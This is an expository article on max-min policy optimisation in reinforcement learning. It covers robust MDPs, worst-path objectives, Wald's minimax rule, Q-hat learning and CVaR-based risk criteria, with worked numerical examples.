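# Max-min policy optimisation: choosing a policy by its worst-case expected return

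## Expected return and worst-case expected return

Max-min policy optimisation is a reinforcement learning approach that chooses a policy by how well it does in the worst case, rather than on average, as is usual. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act so as to collect reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Most environments involve chance, so the same policy can do well on one run and badly on another, and the natural way to give it a single score is to average over many runs. But that average can be high even if the policy occasionally does very badly, and it depends on a description of the environment that may be wrong.

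Heger (1994) raised the first of these worries early, in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, calling the expected value a potentially "treacherous" criterion. Heger noted that most people in the field had ignored alternatives that decision theory had long offered, and gave algorithms for one of them, the minimax criterion.

### Policies, trajectories and returns

The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines an MDP by finite sets of states and actions, a starting distribution $p_0$ over the states, the probability $P(s,a,s')$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and the reward $r(s,a,s')$ for that transition. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The transition probabilities $P$ are together called the model, or transition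 kernel.

In the most general case, a policy $\pi$ maps everything the agent has seen so far to a probability distribution over actions. Simpler policies, called stationary policies, depend only on the current state, and the simplest assign a single action to each state.

Now let the process run. Chance draws a first state from $p_0$, the policy supplies an action, the model supplies the probabilities for the next state, and so on. One complete run produces a trajectory $(s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$. Its return is the discounted sum of the rewards along it:

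$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 ten steps away adds about 0.35 to the return. Discounting also keeps the infinite sum finite. If no reward exceeds 1, no return can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$.

Neither the policy nor the model determines by itself how likely a trajectory is. Together they do. For a stationary policy, the probability that a run begins with $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, s_2$ is a product in which the two take turns:

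$$p_0(s_0)\;\pi(a_0 \mid s_0)\;P(s_0,a_0,s_1)\;\pi(a_1 \mid s_1)\;P(s_1,a_1,s_2)$$

A result in probability theory, the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, guarantees that these finite products fit together into one probability distribution over infinite trajectories.

For example, a small MDP from Grand-Clément's notes has a starting state, a good state G and a bad state B. From the start, action $a_1$ leads to G with probability $p$ and to B otherwise, while action $a_2$ leads to B with probability $p$ and to G otherwise. Both G and B lead straight back to the start, and the only reward is 1 for each visit to G. Suppose the agent always takes $a_1$, the discount factor is 0.9, and the run stops after four steps. The agent then visits G or B twice, so there are four possible trajectories.

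| States visited | Return | Probability if p = 0.8 | Probability if p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G, then G | 1.629 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| G, then B | 0.900 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| B, then G | 0.729 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| B, then B | 0 | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Expected return | | 1.303 | 0.489 |

The two values of $p$ define two models. The trajectories and their returns are the same in both, and only the weights differ. An expected return therefore depends on both the policy and the model, while a return depends only on the trajectory.

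The standard objective takes one model as given and looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}[R]$$

Many texts leave $P$ out of the notation because it never changes in the standard problem. For the worst case, it is better to include $P$.

The literature uses these terms more loosely. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) uses "return" for the average. The survey from which many papers take the worst-case criterion also does this, and using the word in two senses causes some trouble there.

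### The criterion in the 2015 survey

In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) divided the field's methods into those that change how the agent explores and those that change what it optimises, which include the worst-case criterion. They justified this criterion on the grounds that even an optimal policy may perform poorly in some cases, either because the environment is random ("inherent uncertainty") or because the designer does not know the transition probabilities exactly ("parameter uncertainty").

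For inherent uncertainty they define the objective as maximising "the expectation of the return with respect to the worst case scenario", and add in brackets that this means the worst outcome. The formula is

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \min_{\omega \in \Omega^{\pi}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\omega}[R]$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of policies under consideration and $\Omega^{\pi}$ is a set of trajectories that occur under the policy $\pi$. The survey explains $\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\omega}$ as the expectation with respect to the policy and the trajectory. It prints the trajectory as $w$; Szlak and Shamir (2021), in *Replay For Safety*, repeat the formula with $\omega$.

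We evaluate a max-min expression from the inside out. We first average the return for a fixed policy and one member $\omega$ of the set. Keeping the policy fixed, we then find the lowest such average over the set. Finally, we choose the policy whose lowest average is highest.

The innermost expectation is a problem if $\omega$ is one complete trajectory. The trajectory contains every state and action, and the reward in the survey's MDP depends only on these, so the return is a fixed number and there is nothing to average. This is true even if the policy is randomised, because $\omega$ includes the actions the policy actually produced. In Szlak and Shamir's setting, the reward for a given transition is itself random, so an expectation could still average over the noise in the rewards, but not over where the agent goes.

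The formula can be fixed in two ways. One is to drop the expectation, which has no effect, and score a policy by the return of its worst possible trajectory. The other is to keep the expectation and take the minimum over models, since the trajectory is still random under each model.

The survey's evidence favours reading "worst case" in this definition as the worst trajectory. The survey explains the definition in terms of an outcome, and the example it borrows from Heger only makes sense under that reading. In that example, one policy has an expected return of $311 + 2\gamma$ and a worst case of $44 + 2\gamma$, while the other has $310 + 2\gamma$ for both. The model is fully known, so the drop from 311 to 44 can only come from an unlucky run. *Risk-Sensitive, Minimax, and Mixed Risk-Neutral/Minimax Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Coraluppi and Marcus, 1998) uses the same reading,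 the worst-path objective; García and Fernández cite later work by the pair for this criterion. The 1998 formula is in costs, so the worst case is a maximum. It is the maximum of a sum, with no expectation, over the trajectories that have non-zero probability under the policy. Coraluppi and Marcus point out that how probable a trajectory is makes no further difference.

For parameter uncertainty the survey gives a separate definition, and here the expectation has real work to do:

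$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}[R]$$

The uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ contains the models that might be the true one. It could include every model whose transition probabilities lie within some margin of an estimate from data. The expected return under each model is still an average over all the trajectories that the policy and the model can produce. The policy's worst-case expected return is the lowest of these averages, so only the choice of model is pessimistic. An MDP with an uncertainty set in place of a single model is called a robust MDP.

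This version is now called "robust". *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines a policy's robust expected return as its worst-case expected return over the uncertainty set, and Grand-Clément starts from the same objective. Summaries still conflate the two ideas, though. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the survey's worst-case category as optimising the "minimal possible return under adversarial conditions", where "minimal possible return" fits a single bad trajectory but "under adversarial conditions" fits a bad model.

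Ranking policies by worst trajectory and by worst-case expected return gives different results even in the three-state example. Suppose the designer knows only that $p$ is either 0.8 or 0.3, and compares always taking $a_1$ with always taking $a_2$. The worst trajectory visits B twice and returns 0. Both policies can produce it under both models, so they tie when ranked by worst trajectory. Always taking $a_1$ has an expected return of 1.303 if $p = 0.8$ and 0.489 if $p = 0.3$, while always taking $a_2$ has 0.326 and 1.140. The worst-case expected returns are therefore 0.489 and 0.326, so always taking $a_1$ is the better of the two policies by this criterion.

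The minimum over trajectories is also taken over a set, $\Omega^{\pi}$, that depends on the policy, whereas the uncertainty set in a robust MDP is the same for every policy. Changing the policy may make some trajectories impossible, so the agent can remove a bad trajectory from $\Omega^{\pi}$ by choosing a policy under which it cannot occur. The agent cannot remove a model from the uncertainty set, but it can choose a policy whose expected return is only slightly lower under that model.

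A robust-optimal policy is guaranteed to achieve at least the optimal worst-case value under any model in the uncertainty set, as *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) states formally. This value is an expected return, so a single run can still fall below it. The guarantee does not apply if the true model lies outside the set.

Papers often write "sup" and "inf" where the formulas above have "max" and "min". The difference matters only when a set has no best or worst member. Grand-Clément proves that a robust MDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy if policies may depend on the whole history, and that a fixed policy has a worst model if the uncertainty set is closed (the set is bounded because it contains only probabilities).

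### Two policies and two models

A policy's average expected return across models can be far above its worst case. Policy A has an expected return of 100 under one model and 0 under another. Policy B has 30 under the first and 70 under the second.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Policy B | 30 | 70 | 38 | 30 |

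Suppose first that the designer assigns probability 0.8 to model 1 and 0.2 to model 2. Policy A then has an expected return of $0.8 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 0 = 80$, well above policy B's $0.8 \times 30 + 0.2 \times 70 = 38$.

The worst-case rule uses the same four numbers but ignores the weights. The lowest entry in A's row is 0 and the lowest in B's row is 30, so the rule selects B. Choosing B over A raises the worst-case return by 30 but lowers the average return by 42.

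Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much the weights can be trusted. If $q$ is the probability of model 1, A averages $100q$ and B averages $70 - 40q$, so A's average is higher when $q > 0.5$. Someone who is confident that model 1 is more likely therefore has a reason to choose A, even without knowing $q$ exactly. Someone who has no idea what $q$ is cannot compute either average, but can still compare the lowest number in each row.

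The worst model depends on the policy. In the table, model 2 is the worst for A and model 1 is the worst for B, so the minimum has to be worked out separately for each policy. Choosing the best policy for the one model that looks most hostile is a different procedure and can give a different answer. For example, a designer who considered model 1 the hostile one, because B's expected return is only 30 under it, would choose A and get an expected return of 0 if model 2 turned out to be true.

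The order of the two outer steps matters as well. Max-min commits to a policy first and looks for the worst model afterwards, which gives 30. If the agent could learn the model before choosing, it would take A under model 1 and B under model 2, and the worse of those two results is 70. (The 30 is also the best guarantee only for someone who must pick A or B outright; choosing between them at random can do better.)

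The columns could instead be two outcomes of chance inside a single known model, with true probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The arithmetic is the same, but 80 and 38 are then the ordinary expected returns, and the last column holds the return of each policy's worst trajectory. When the columns are models, each entry is an average over trajectories and may hide a wide spread of returns. For example, the 100 in A's row might come from trajectories that return 250 half the time and −50 the other half. A's worst-case expected return would still be 0, but its worst trajectory would return −50 or less.

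### Wald's rule

The rule is older than reinforcement learning. It comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who first outlined his general theory of decisions in 1939. Wald worked with losses, so his version minimises a maximum. People often call the reward-maximising form Wald's maximin.

In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) considers an experimenter who must act without knowing which probability distribution generates the data. One of his examples is a factory lot with an unknown proportion of defective units. Inspecting every unit costs too much, so the experimenter inspects a sample and then accepts or rejects the lot. A decision function is a complete plan for how much to sample and what to do with each possible result. Its risk under a particular distribution is the average loss it leads to if that distribution is the true one, including the cost of sampling. Wald's minimax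 solution is the decision function with the lowest maximum risk over all the distributions that might be true.

Wald's framework corresponds closely to a robust MDP, with the decision function as the policy, the unknown distribution as the model, and the risk as the negative of the expected return. Wald takes the maximum over distributions, but the risk under each distribution is an average over samples. His rule is therefore an early form of the worst-model criterion, and it gives less support to scoring a policy by its single worst trajectory.

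Wald thought the rule reasonable when no prior distribution over the possible truths exists or the experimenter does not know it. If the experimenter knows the prior, Wald's theory treats the plan with the lowest average risk as an optimal solution. In the table above, the weights 0.8 and 0.2 are the prior.

By 1945 Wald had connected the theory with John von Neumann's theory of games, in which two players have exactly opposed interests. According to a biography on the University of St Andrews website, there is some disagreement about how much the minimax idea owed to von Neumann's 1928 paper. In the game version, the experimenter chooses the decision function and "Nature" chooses the true distribution. Work on robust MDPs still uses the name "nature" for an imagined opponent who sees the policy and picks the worst model for it. Wald wrote that one can "hardly say" that Nature wants to maximise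 the risk, but that, since Nature's choice is unknown, it is "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if it did.

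## Taking the minimum over individual trajectories

The simplest set to minimise over is the set of trajectories that a policy can produce in one known model. Without the redundant expectation, the first formula in the 2015 survey becomes the worst-path objective:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{\omega \in \Omega^{\pi}} R(\omega)$$

Here $R(\omega)$ is the return of trajectory $\omega$, and $\Omega^{\pi}$ is the set just described.

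Suppose a risky policy returns 100 with probability 0.95, 40 with probability 0.04 and −200 with probability 0.01, while a safe policy always returns 60. The risky policy has the higher expected return, 94.6 against 60. Its worst path returns −200, so the worst-path objective selects the safe policy, even though its expected return is 34.6 lower.

### Planning with a minimum in place of an average

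Ordinary planning works backwards. The value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted average of the values of the possible next states, and the value of a state is that of its best action. Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, give the worst-path version for runs of fixed length. With discounting it reads

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{s' :\, P(s,a,s')>0} V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a)$$

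The only change is that a minimum over possible next states replaces the average. The minimum can be computed state by state because the worst continuation from $s'$ does not depend on how the agent got there. The worst path from $s$ is therefore a step to the worst next state, followed by the worst path from there.

Choosing actions at random cannot improve the result, because any action the policy takes with non-zero probability adds its worst continuation to $\Omega^{\pi}$. A randomised policy therefore scores no better than the worst action it might take.

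The recursion uses the transition probabilities only in the condition under the minimum, to determine which transitions are possible. Suppose the probability of the −200 outcome falls by a factor of a billion, to $10^{-11}$, and the lost probability is added to the outcome of 100. The expected return of the risky policy rises to 97.6, but its worst path still returns −200. If the probability falls to zero, the worst path returns 40.

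### Heger's Q-hat learning

The recursion needs a list of the possible transitions. Heger's 1994 algorithm, Q-hat learning, does without one and learns from experience, as ordinary Q-learning does for expected return. Heger wrote it for costs; García and Fernández give the update for rewards:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) \leftarrow \min\Big(\hat{Q}(s,a),\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s',a')\Big)$$

The agent keeps a table with one entry for each state-action pair. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, it receives a reward $r$ and arrives in $s'$. It looks up the highest entry for $s'$, discounts it and adds $r$, which gives an estimate of the return based on this one transition. The agent replaces the stored entry for $s$ and $a$ only if the new estimate is lower.

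Ordinary Q-learning instead moves the entry a small part of the way towards each new estimate, so good and bad transitions average out. In Q-hat learning, an entry can fall but never rise. The table must therefore start at or above the true values, for example at $1/(1-\gamma)$ if no reward exceeds 1. If a single faulty reading makes an entry too low, no later experience can correct it.

The two policies above can be treated as two actions in a one-step problem, where both entries start at 200 and the agent always picks the action with the higher entry. Trying each action once usually lowers the entries to 100 and 60. The agent then keeps taking the risky action until it returns something other than 100, which takes 20 tries on average. That return is 40 four times out of five and −200 otherwise. Either one lowers the risky entry below 60, so the agent correctly switches to the safe action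 for good, usually without having seen a return of −200.

### Learning which transitions are possible

Du and colleagues based a guarantee on this one-sided error. Before each episode, their algorithm, MaxWP, runs the worst-path recursion using only the next states observed so far, then follows the policy with the highest estimated value. An unobserved next state can only lower the minimum, so the estimates can be too high but not too low. If an action's estimated value is too high, the agent keeps choosing that action and eventually observes the missing next state, so the algorithm needs no separate exploration bonus.

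Their measure of performance is regret, the shortfall in worst-path return against the best policy, added up over all episodes. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret of MaxWP is at most of order

$$\sum_{s,a} \frac{H}{v(s,a)\, p(s,a)} \log\frac{SA}{\delta}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, and $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. The factor $p(s,a)$ is the probability of the rarest possible next state. The factor $v(s,a)$ is the lowest probability with which any policy that can reach the pair $(s,a)$ visits it during an episode. The number of episodes does not appear, so the total regret stops growing once the agent knows which transitions exist. A lower bound contains the same two probabilities, so no algorithm can avoid depending on them.

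In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, Deng, Khan and Zou (2025) removed the problem of reaching rare states by assuming a simulator that can draw a next state for any state and action. Finding an optimal policy then takes on the order of $SA/p_{\min}$ draws, up to a logarithmic factor, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero transition probability in the model. They also prove a matching lower bound.

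A short calculation shows where this comes from. A next state with probability $p_{\min}$ fails to appear in $N$ draws with probability $(1-p_{\min})^N$, which is at most $e^{-p_{\min}N}$. The recursion is exact if the worst next state has appeared for each of the $SA$ pairs. The chance that at least one is missing is at most $SA\,e^{-p_{\min}N}$, and this falls to $\delta$ when

$$N = \frac{1}{p_{\min}} \log\frac{SA}{\delta}$$

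With 100 states, 4 actions, $p_{\min} = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is about 900 draws for each pair and 360,000 in all.

The bound does not depend on the accuracy sought, $\epsilon$. For expected return, the number of draws grows as $1/\epsilon^2$ because the agent has to estimate probabilities. For the worst path, the agent has to find every worst next state. Once it has found them all, its policy is exactly optimal. Until then, the error may be large, and accepting less accuracy does not make a missing state easier to find. The bound does not depend on the discount factor for the same reason.

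However, someone who does not know $p_{\min}$ cannot use the formula to decide when to stop sampling. A state that has not appeared in a thousand draws may be impossible or just rare. Du and colleagues therefore could not put a confidence interval around a minimum, and they left open the problem of identifying the best policy. If the −200 outcome became a billion times rarer, the worst-path return would not change, but finding the outcome by sampling would take a billion times as many draws.

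### The charge of excessive pessimism

Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, called the worst-case criterion "typically too restrictive". García and Fernández agree, because the criterion takes account of severe but extremely rare events that may never happen.

They also describe an experiment by Gaskett (2003) that tested Q-hat learning in a grid world with a cliff and random movements. The agent always chose the action with the highest entry, and it did not reach the goal. Gaskett found the algorithm so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good. This is probably because any step can go wrong, so the worst path of every route to the goal contains enough slips to ruin it, and the agent has no reason to set out. The tie in the previous section's three-state example was a milder form of this problem.

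One reply is that some uses call for this much caution. Du and colleagues give the example of clinical treatment planning, where the worst case can be disastrous. Even there, someone has to decide which events count as possible. Once an event is counted, its probability doesn't affect the minimum, so this decision can determine the policy.

Other replies soften the criterion. García and Fernández describe Heger's α-value, which ignores the lowest returns if their total probability is less than α. With α at 2%, the risky policy scores 40 because the −200 return has a probability of only 1%, but it would also score 40 if that return were −2 million.

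Gaskett's own remedy, β-pessimistic Q-learning, replaces the highest entry for the next state by a mixture of the highest and the lowest:

$$r + \gamma\Big[(1-\beta)\max_{a'} Q(s',a') + \beta \min_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big]$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ gives ordinary Q-learning. With $\beta = 0.5$ the agent was about as pessimistic as under Q-hat learning, although it sometimes reached the goal. The formula takes the minimum over the agent's next actions, not over the possible next states, so even $\beta = 1$ does not give the worst-path recursion.

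Mihatsch and Neuneier changed the learning step instead. Their algorithm gives more weight to transitions that turn out worse than expected and less to those that turn out better, and one parameter sets the strength of the effect. Q-hat learning is more extreme, since it accepts every downward correction in full and ignores every upward one.

### CVaR as the intermediate case

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes account of both how bad the bad outcomes are and how likely they are. It is the average return over the worst fraction α of trajectories. For the risky policy at α = 5%, the worst 5% consists of the 1% that return −200 and the 4% that return 40, so

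$$\text{CVaR}_{0.05} = \frac{0.01 \times (-200) + 0.04 \times 40}{0.05} = -8$$

If the boundary falls inside a group of equal returns, only part of the group counts. At α = 2%, the worst 2% is the 1% at −200 and another 1% at 40, with an average of −80. Petrik (2023), in *Safe RL*, warns against a common shortcut, which is to average all returns up to and including the one at the boundary. Here the shortcut would include the whole 4% at 40 and give −8 again. The correct general definition is

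$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(R) = \max_{z} \Big\{ z - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(z-R)^+\big] \Big\}$$

where $(z-R)^+$ is the amount by which the return falls short of $z$, or zero if it does not.

CVaR can also be written as a minimum. Let $p(\omega)$ be the probability of trajectory $\omega$ under the policy and the model, and let an opponent multiply each probability by a weight $\xi(\omega)$. The weights must lie between 0 and $1/\alpha$, and the new probabilities must still add up to 1. Then

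$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(R) = \min_{\xi} \sum_{\omega} p(\omega)\,\xi(\omega)\,R(\omega)$$

This is the dual form. To derive it, take any number $z$ and any permitted weights. Because the new probabilities add up to 1,

$$\sum_{\omega} p\,\xi R \;=\; z + \sum_{\omega} p\,\xi\,(R-z) \;\ge\; z - \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{\omega} p\,(z-R)^+$$

The inequality holds because trajectories with returns above $z$ make no negative contribution, and those below $z$ have a weight of at most $1/\alpha$. So no reweighting can push the average below the value in the general definition. One reweighting reaches that value. It gives the full weight $1/\alpha$ to the worst trajectories, working upwards until the new probabilities add up to 1, and zero to the rest. The two sides are equal when $z$ is the return at which this process stops.

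For the risky policy at 5%, the largest permitted weight is 20. The opponent raises the probability of −200 from 0.01 to 0.2 and the probability of 40 from 0.04 to 0.8, which leaves a probability of 0 for 100. The average is then $0.2 \times (-200) + 0.8 \times 40 = -8$, as before.

Both extremes follow from the cap on the weights. At α = 1 no weight can exceed 1, so every weight must equal 1 for the probabilities to add up to 1, and CVaR is the expected return. The cap rises as α falls, and once α is no larger than the probability of the worst trajectory, the opponent can move all the probability onto it, so CVaR equals that trajectory's return. The opponent cannot give probability to an impossible trajectory, because the weights only multiply existing probabilities.

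The table gives the CVaR of the risky policy, first as described and then with the −200 outcome a billion times rarer.

| Fraction α | Probability of −200 is 0.01 | Probability of −200 is $10^{-11}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (expected return) | 94.6 | 97.6 |
| 0.2 | 73 | 88 |
| 0.1 | 46 | 76 |
| 0.05 | −8 | 52 |
| 0.01 | −200 | 40 |
| Worst path | −200 | −200 |

The safe policy scores 60 in every row. In the first column it becomes the better choice when α drops below 13.5%, and in the second when α drops below 6%.

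In the dual form the inner minimum ranges over probability distributions on trajectories, so the expectation in the survey's formula is no longer redundant.

### CVaR of the whole return and CVaR at each step

So far CVaR has applied once, to the return of the whole trajectory. This is static CVaR. Iterated CVaR applies the same operation at every step, by putting it where the worst-path recursion has a minimum:

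$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \text{CVaR}_{\alpha}\big(V(s')\big)$$

Static and iterated CVaR can differ a lot. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin twice and gets a reward of 1 for each head, with no discounting. The return is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Static CVaR at 50% averages the worst half of this distribution, which is a quarter at 0 and a quarter at 1, and gives 0.5. Iterated CVaR takes the worst half of each toss, which is tails both times, and gives 0.

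Now suppose that a single draw at the start decides the total, with the same three probabilities. The distribution of returns is the same, but iterated CVaR is now 0.5. Petrik lists it as a drawback that iterated CVaR can give different scores to two policies with identical distributions of returns, depending on when the chance events happen.

Iterated CVaR also becomes more pessimistic over longer runs. The opponent may multiply a probability by up to $1/\alpha$ at each step, so over ten steps at α = 5% it can put all the weight on a trajectory with a probability of about $10^{-13}$. Du and colleagues see this as an advantage where the agent must never enter a catastrophic state, as with an unmanned helicopter that must not crash even if a control fails during the flight. They consider static CVaR better suited to finance, where later gains can make up for losses.

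Iterated CVaR is easy to plan with because its recursion works state by state. Deng and colleagues show that iterated CVaR is equivalent to a robust MDP in which nature may raise each transition probability by a factor of at most $1/\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is no larger than $p_{\min}$, the recursion is identical to the worst-path recursion.

### Why static CVaR resists step-by-step planning

Averaging within each branch of a process and then across the branches gives the same number as averaging everything at once. Petrik notes that the minimum also has this property, called the tower property, but that CVaR does not, as the two coin tosses show. The worst 5% of all trajectories may come entirely from one branch instead of including the worst 5% of each.

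An optimal policy for static CVaR may therefore need to depend on the history, even though the model is Markov. An agent that has collected a large reward may be able to gamble without any risk of ending up with a return in the worst 5%, while an agent in the same state that has collected less may not.

A 2016 result by Pflug and Pichler seemed to offer a way round this. For a fixed policy, static CVaR at level α equals a reweighted average of the CVaRs of the branches, if each branch gets its own level:

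$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(R) = \min_{\xi} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\xi(s')\,\text{CVaR}_{\alpha\xi(s')}(R \mid s')$$

If the opponent doubles the weight of a branch, that branch's CVaR is taken at twice the level. In 2015, Chow and colleagues had already used this kind of decomposition for planning. They added the current risk level to the state and chose the best action for each combination of state and level. Many later papers adopted the method.

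In *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Hau, Delage and colleagues proved that it can fail, however finely the algorithm divides the risk levels. In their counterexample, α is 0.5 and the run starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first state, the agent can either accept a certain 0 or take a gamble that returns −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. In the second state, it always gets 10.

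Only two deterministic policies exist, and randomising between them does not help. If the agent gambles, the worst half of the outcomes is the 20% at −50 plus 30% at 10, which averages −14. If it declines, the worst half is all zeros. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the decomposition gives 4.

The error comes from the order of the maximum and the minimum. The calculation lets the agent choose its action after the opponent has chosen the weights, whereas a real policy has to be fixed first. If the opponent raises the probability of the first state to 1, the risk level there also becomes 1, so the decomposition values the gamble at its plain average of 40 and the agent takes it. If the opponent sets the probability to 0.5, the gamble scores −5 overall and declining scores 5, so the agent declines. The opponent does best at 0.6, where both actions score 4. The order of choice mattered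 in the same way for policies A and B in the previous section.

Hau and colleagues confirm that the decomposition is correct for a fixed policy whose actions do not depend on the opponent's weights, which may be why the mistake went unnoticed for so long. They also show that a similar decomposition works for value at risk, the return at the boundary of the worst fraction α. That decomposition takes a maximum over levels instead of a minimum, and the order of two maxima does not affect the result.

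Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, looked for the cause in the evaluation of a single policy. If the policy's actions depend on the running risk level, changing the opponent's weights also changes the actions. The worst reweighting of whole trajectories may then require a risk level at which the policy would have acted differently, in which case no sequence of step-by-step weights can produce that reweighting. Because this leaves the opponent with too few options, the calculated value can exceed the true CVaR but never fall below it.

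They also showed that a single policy of this kind cannot always be optimal at every starting risk level. In their example, starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 require three different actions in the same state, but the running level on arrival is 0.5 in all three cases. A policy that depends only on the state and the running level cannot choose a different action for each starting level. Godbout and Durand conclude that it is better to train a separate policy for each risk level of interest. Their proofs cover deterministic policies and runs of finite length.

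An older method avoids the problem by tracking the reward collected so far instead of the risk level. It starts from the general definition of CVaR, in which the agent maximises over both $z$ and policies, and these maximisations can be done in either order. For a fixed $z$, the task is to minimise the expected amount by which the return falls short of $z$, which is an ordinary planning problem once the state includes the accumulated reward. The planner repeats this for different values of $z$. Hau and colleagues note that their counterexample does not affect this method. Its disadvantage is computational, since the accumulated reward is continuous even when the original problem has only a few states.

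Changing the risk measure is another option. Su, Hau and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, developed a form of Q-learning for the entropic risk measure,

$$-\frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta R}\big]$$

which also runs from the expected return, as β approaches 0, to the worst path, as β goes to infinity. It has the tower property, so step-by-step planning works, and Su and colleagues' algorithm converges to an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, provided β is small enough to keep the values finite. For the risky policy above, the measure is 79.8 at β = 0.01 and −153.9 at β = 0.1. The right β is harder to choose than a fraction of trajectories, because its effect depends on the units of reward. Recording the same rewards in cents instead of dollars makes a given β a hundred times more cautious.

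## Taking the minimum over the models that generate trajectories

The criteria in the previous section treat the transition probabilities as known. If the designer is unsure of them, the minimum can range over models instead of trajectories, as in the robust MDP objective:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}[R]$$

After the agent commits to a policy, nature picks one model, and every random outcome in the run is drawn from that model. Grand-Clément points out that the two sides are unequal, because the policy may react to everything that happens during the run, while nature cannot change the model.

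This objective can be much milder than judging a policy by its worst path, as the risky policy from the previous section shows. Suppose the designer knows only that the probability $u$ of the −200 outcome lies between 0 and 0.03, and that the probability of the 100 outcome adjusts so that the probabilities sum to 1. The policy's expected return is $97.6 - 300u$, so its worst case is 88.6, well above the safe policy's 60. The safe policy becomes the better choice only if the set includes values of $u$ above about 0.125. The choice of policy can therefore depend heavily on how the designer chooses the set.

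### Where the uncertainty set comes from

The simplest set is a short list of scenarios, such as one model of demand for a boom and another for a recession.

In a second method, the designer estimates each transition probability by its observed frequency $\hat{P}(s,a,s')$ and admits every model within some margin of the estimates. Grand-Clément suggests a separate margin for each transition, depending on the number of observations. Suppose that 70 of 100 recorded uses of action $a_1$ in the three-state example led to G. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.136 at 95% confidence, so the set contains every $p$ from 0.564 to 0.836. Over four steps, always taking $a_1$ has an expected return of $1.629p$, which is 1.140 at the estimate and 0.919 in the worst case. With 10,000 records and the same frequency, the margin shrinks to 0.0136 and the worst case rises to 1.118.

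If the method of building the set captures the true model 95% of the time, the policy's worst-case expected return over the set is a lower bound on its true expected return at least 95% of the time. The bound may hold more often, because a true model outside the set can still give the policy a return at or above it.

Frequencies are of little use when the state is a position in space and no state occurs twice. Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues dealt with this case for deterministic environments in *Towards Min Max Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. Their set contains every environment that reproduces all the recorded transitions and does not change too abruptly between them. If two states are a distance $d$ apart, the same action may give rewards that differ by at most $L_\rho d$ and next states that differ by at most $L_f d$. The designer must supply both constants.

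Suppose that $L_\rho = 10$ and the agent has one decision to make. The only record of action $u$ is from a state 0.3 away, with a reward of 5, so its reward in the current state could be as low as 2. The only record of action $v$ is from a state 0.05 away, with a reward of 3, so its reward in the current state is at least 2.5. The max-min choice is $v$, although $u$ has the higher recorded reward.

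Because nothing is random, each environment in the set produces one trajectory for a given sequence of actions, and the minimum over models is also a minimum over trajectories. Finding it exactly over several steps is a non-convex problem, so a standard solver may stop at a value that is too high. Fonteneau and colleagues therefore maximise a lower bound. They string recorded transitions together as if one followed another, add up the rewards, and subtract a penalty for every jump from the end $y$ of one record to the start $x$ of the next. With $k$ steps left to go, the penalty is

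$$L_\rho\,(1 + L_f + \dots + L_f^{\,k-1})\,\lVert y - x\rVert$$

Finding the best string is a shortest-path problem, and the computation grows with the square of the number of records. The bound approaches the true return as the records fill the space, and once they are dense enough, the algorithm returns an optimal sequence of actions.

Fonteneau and colleagues tested the algorithm on a task in which a robot must get round a puddle with large negative rewards. One dataset covered the area evenly, while the other left out the transitions with those rewards. They found that the algorithm can be more cautious than methods that combine planning with function approximation. Those methods assume that a poorly covered area behaves like its neighbours, whereas this algorithm penalises every gap in the data. The guarantee depends on two constants, and if the designer sets them too low, the true environment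 may not be in the set.

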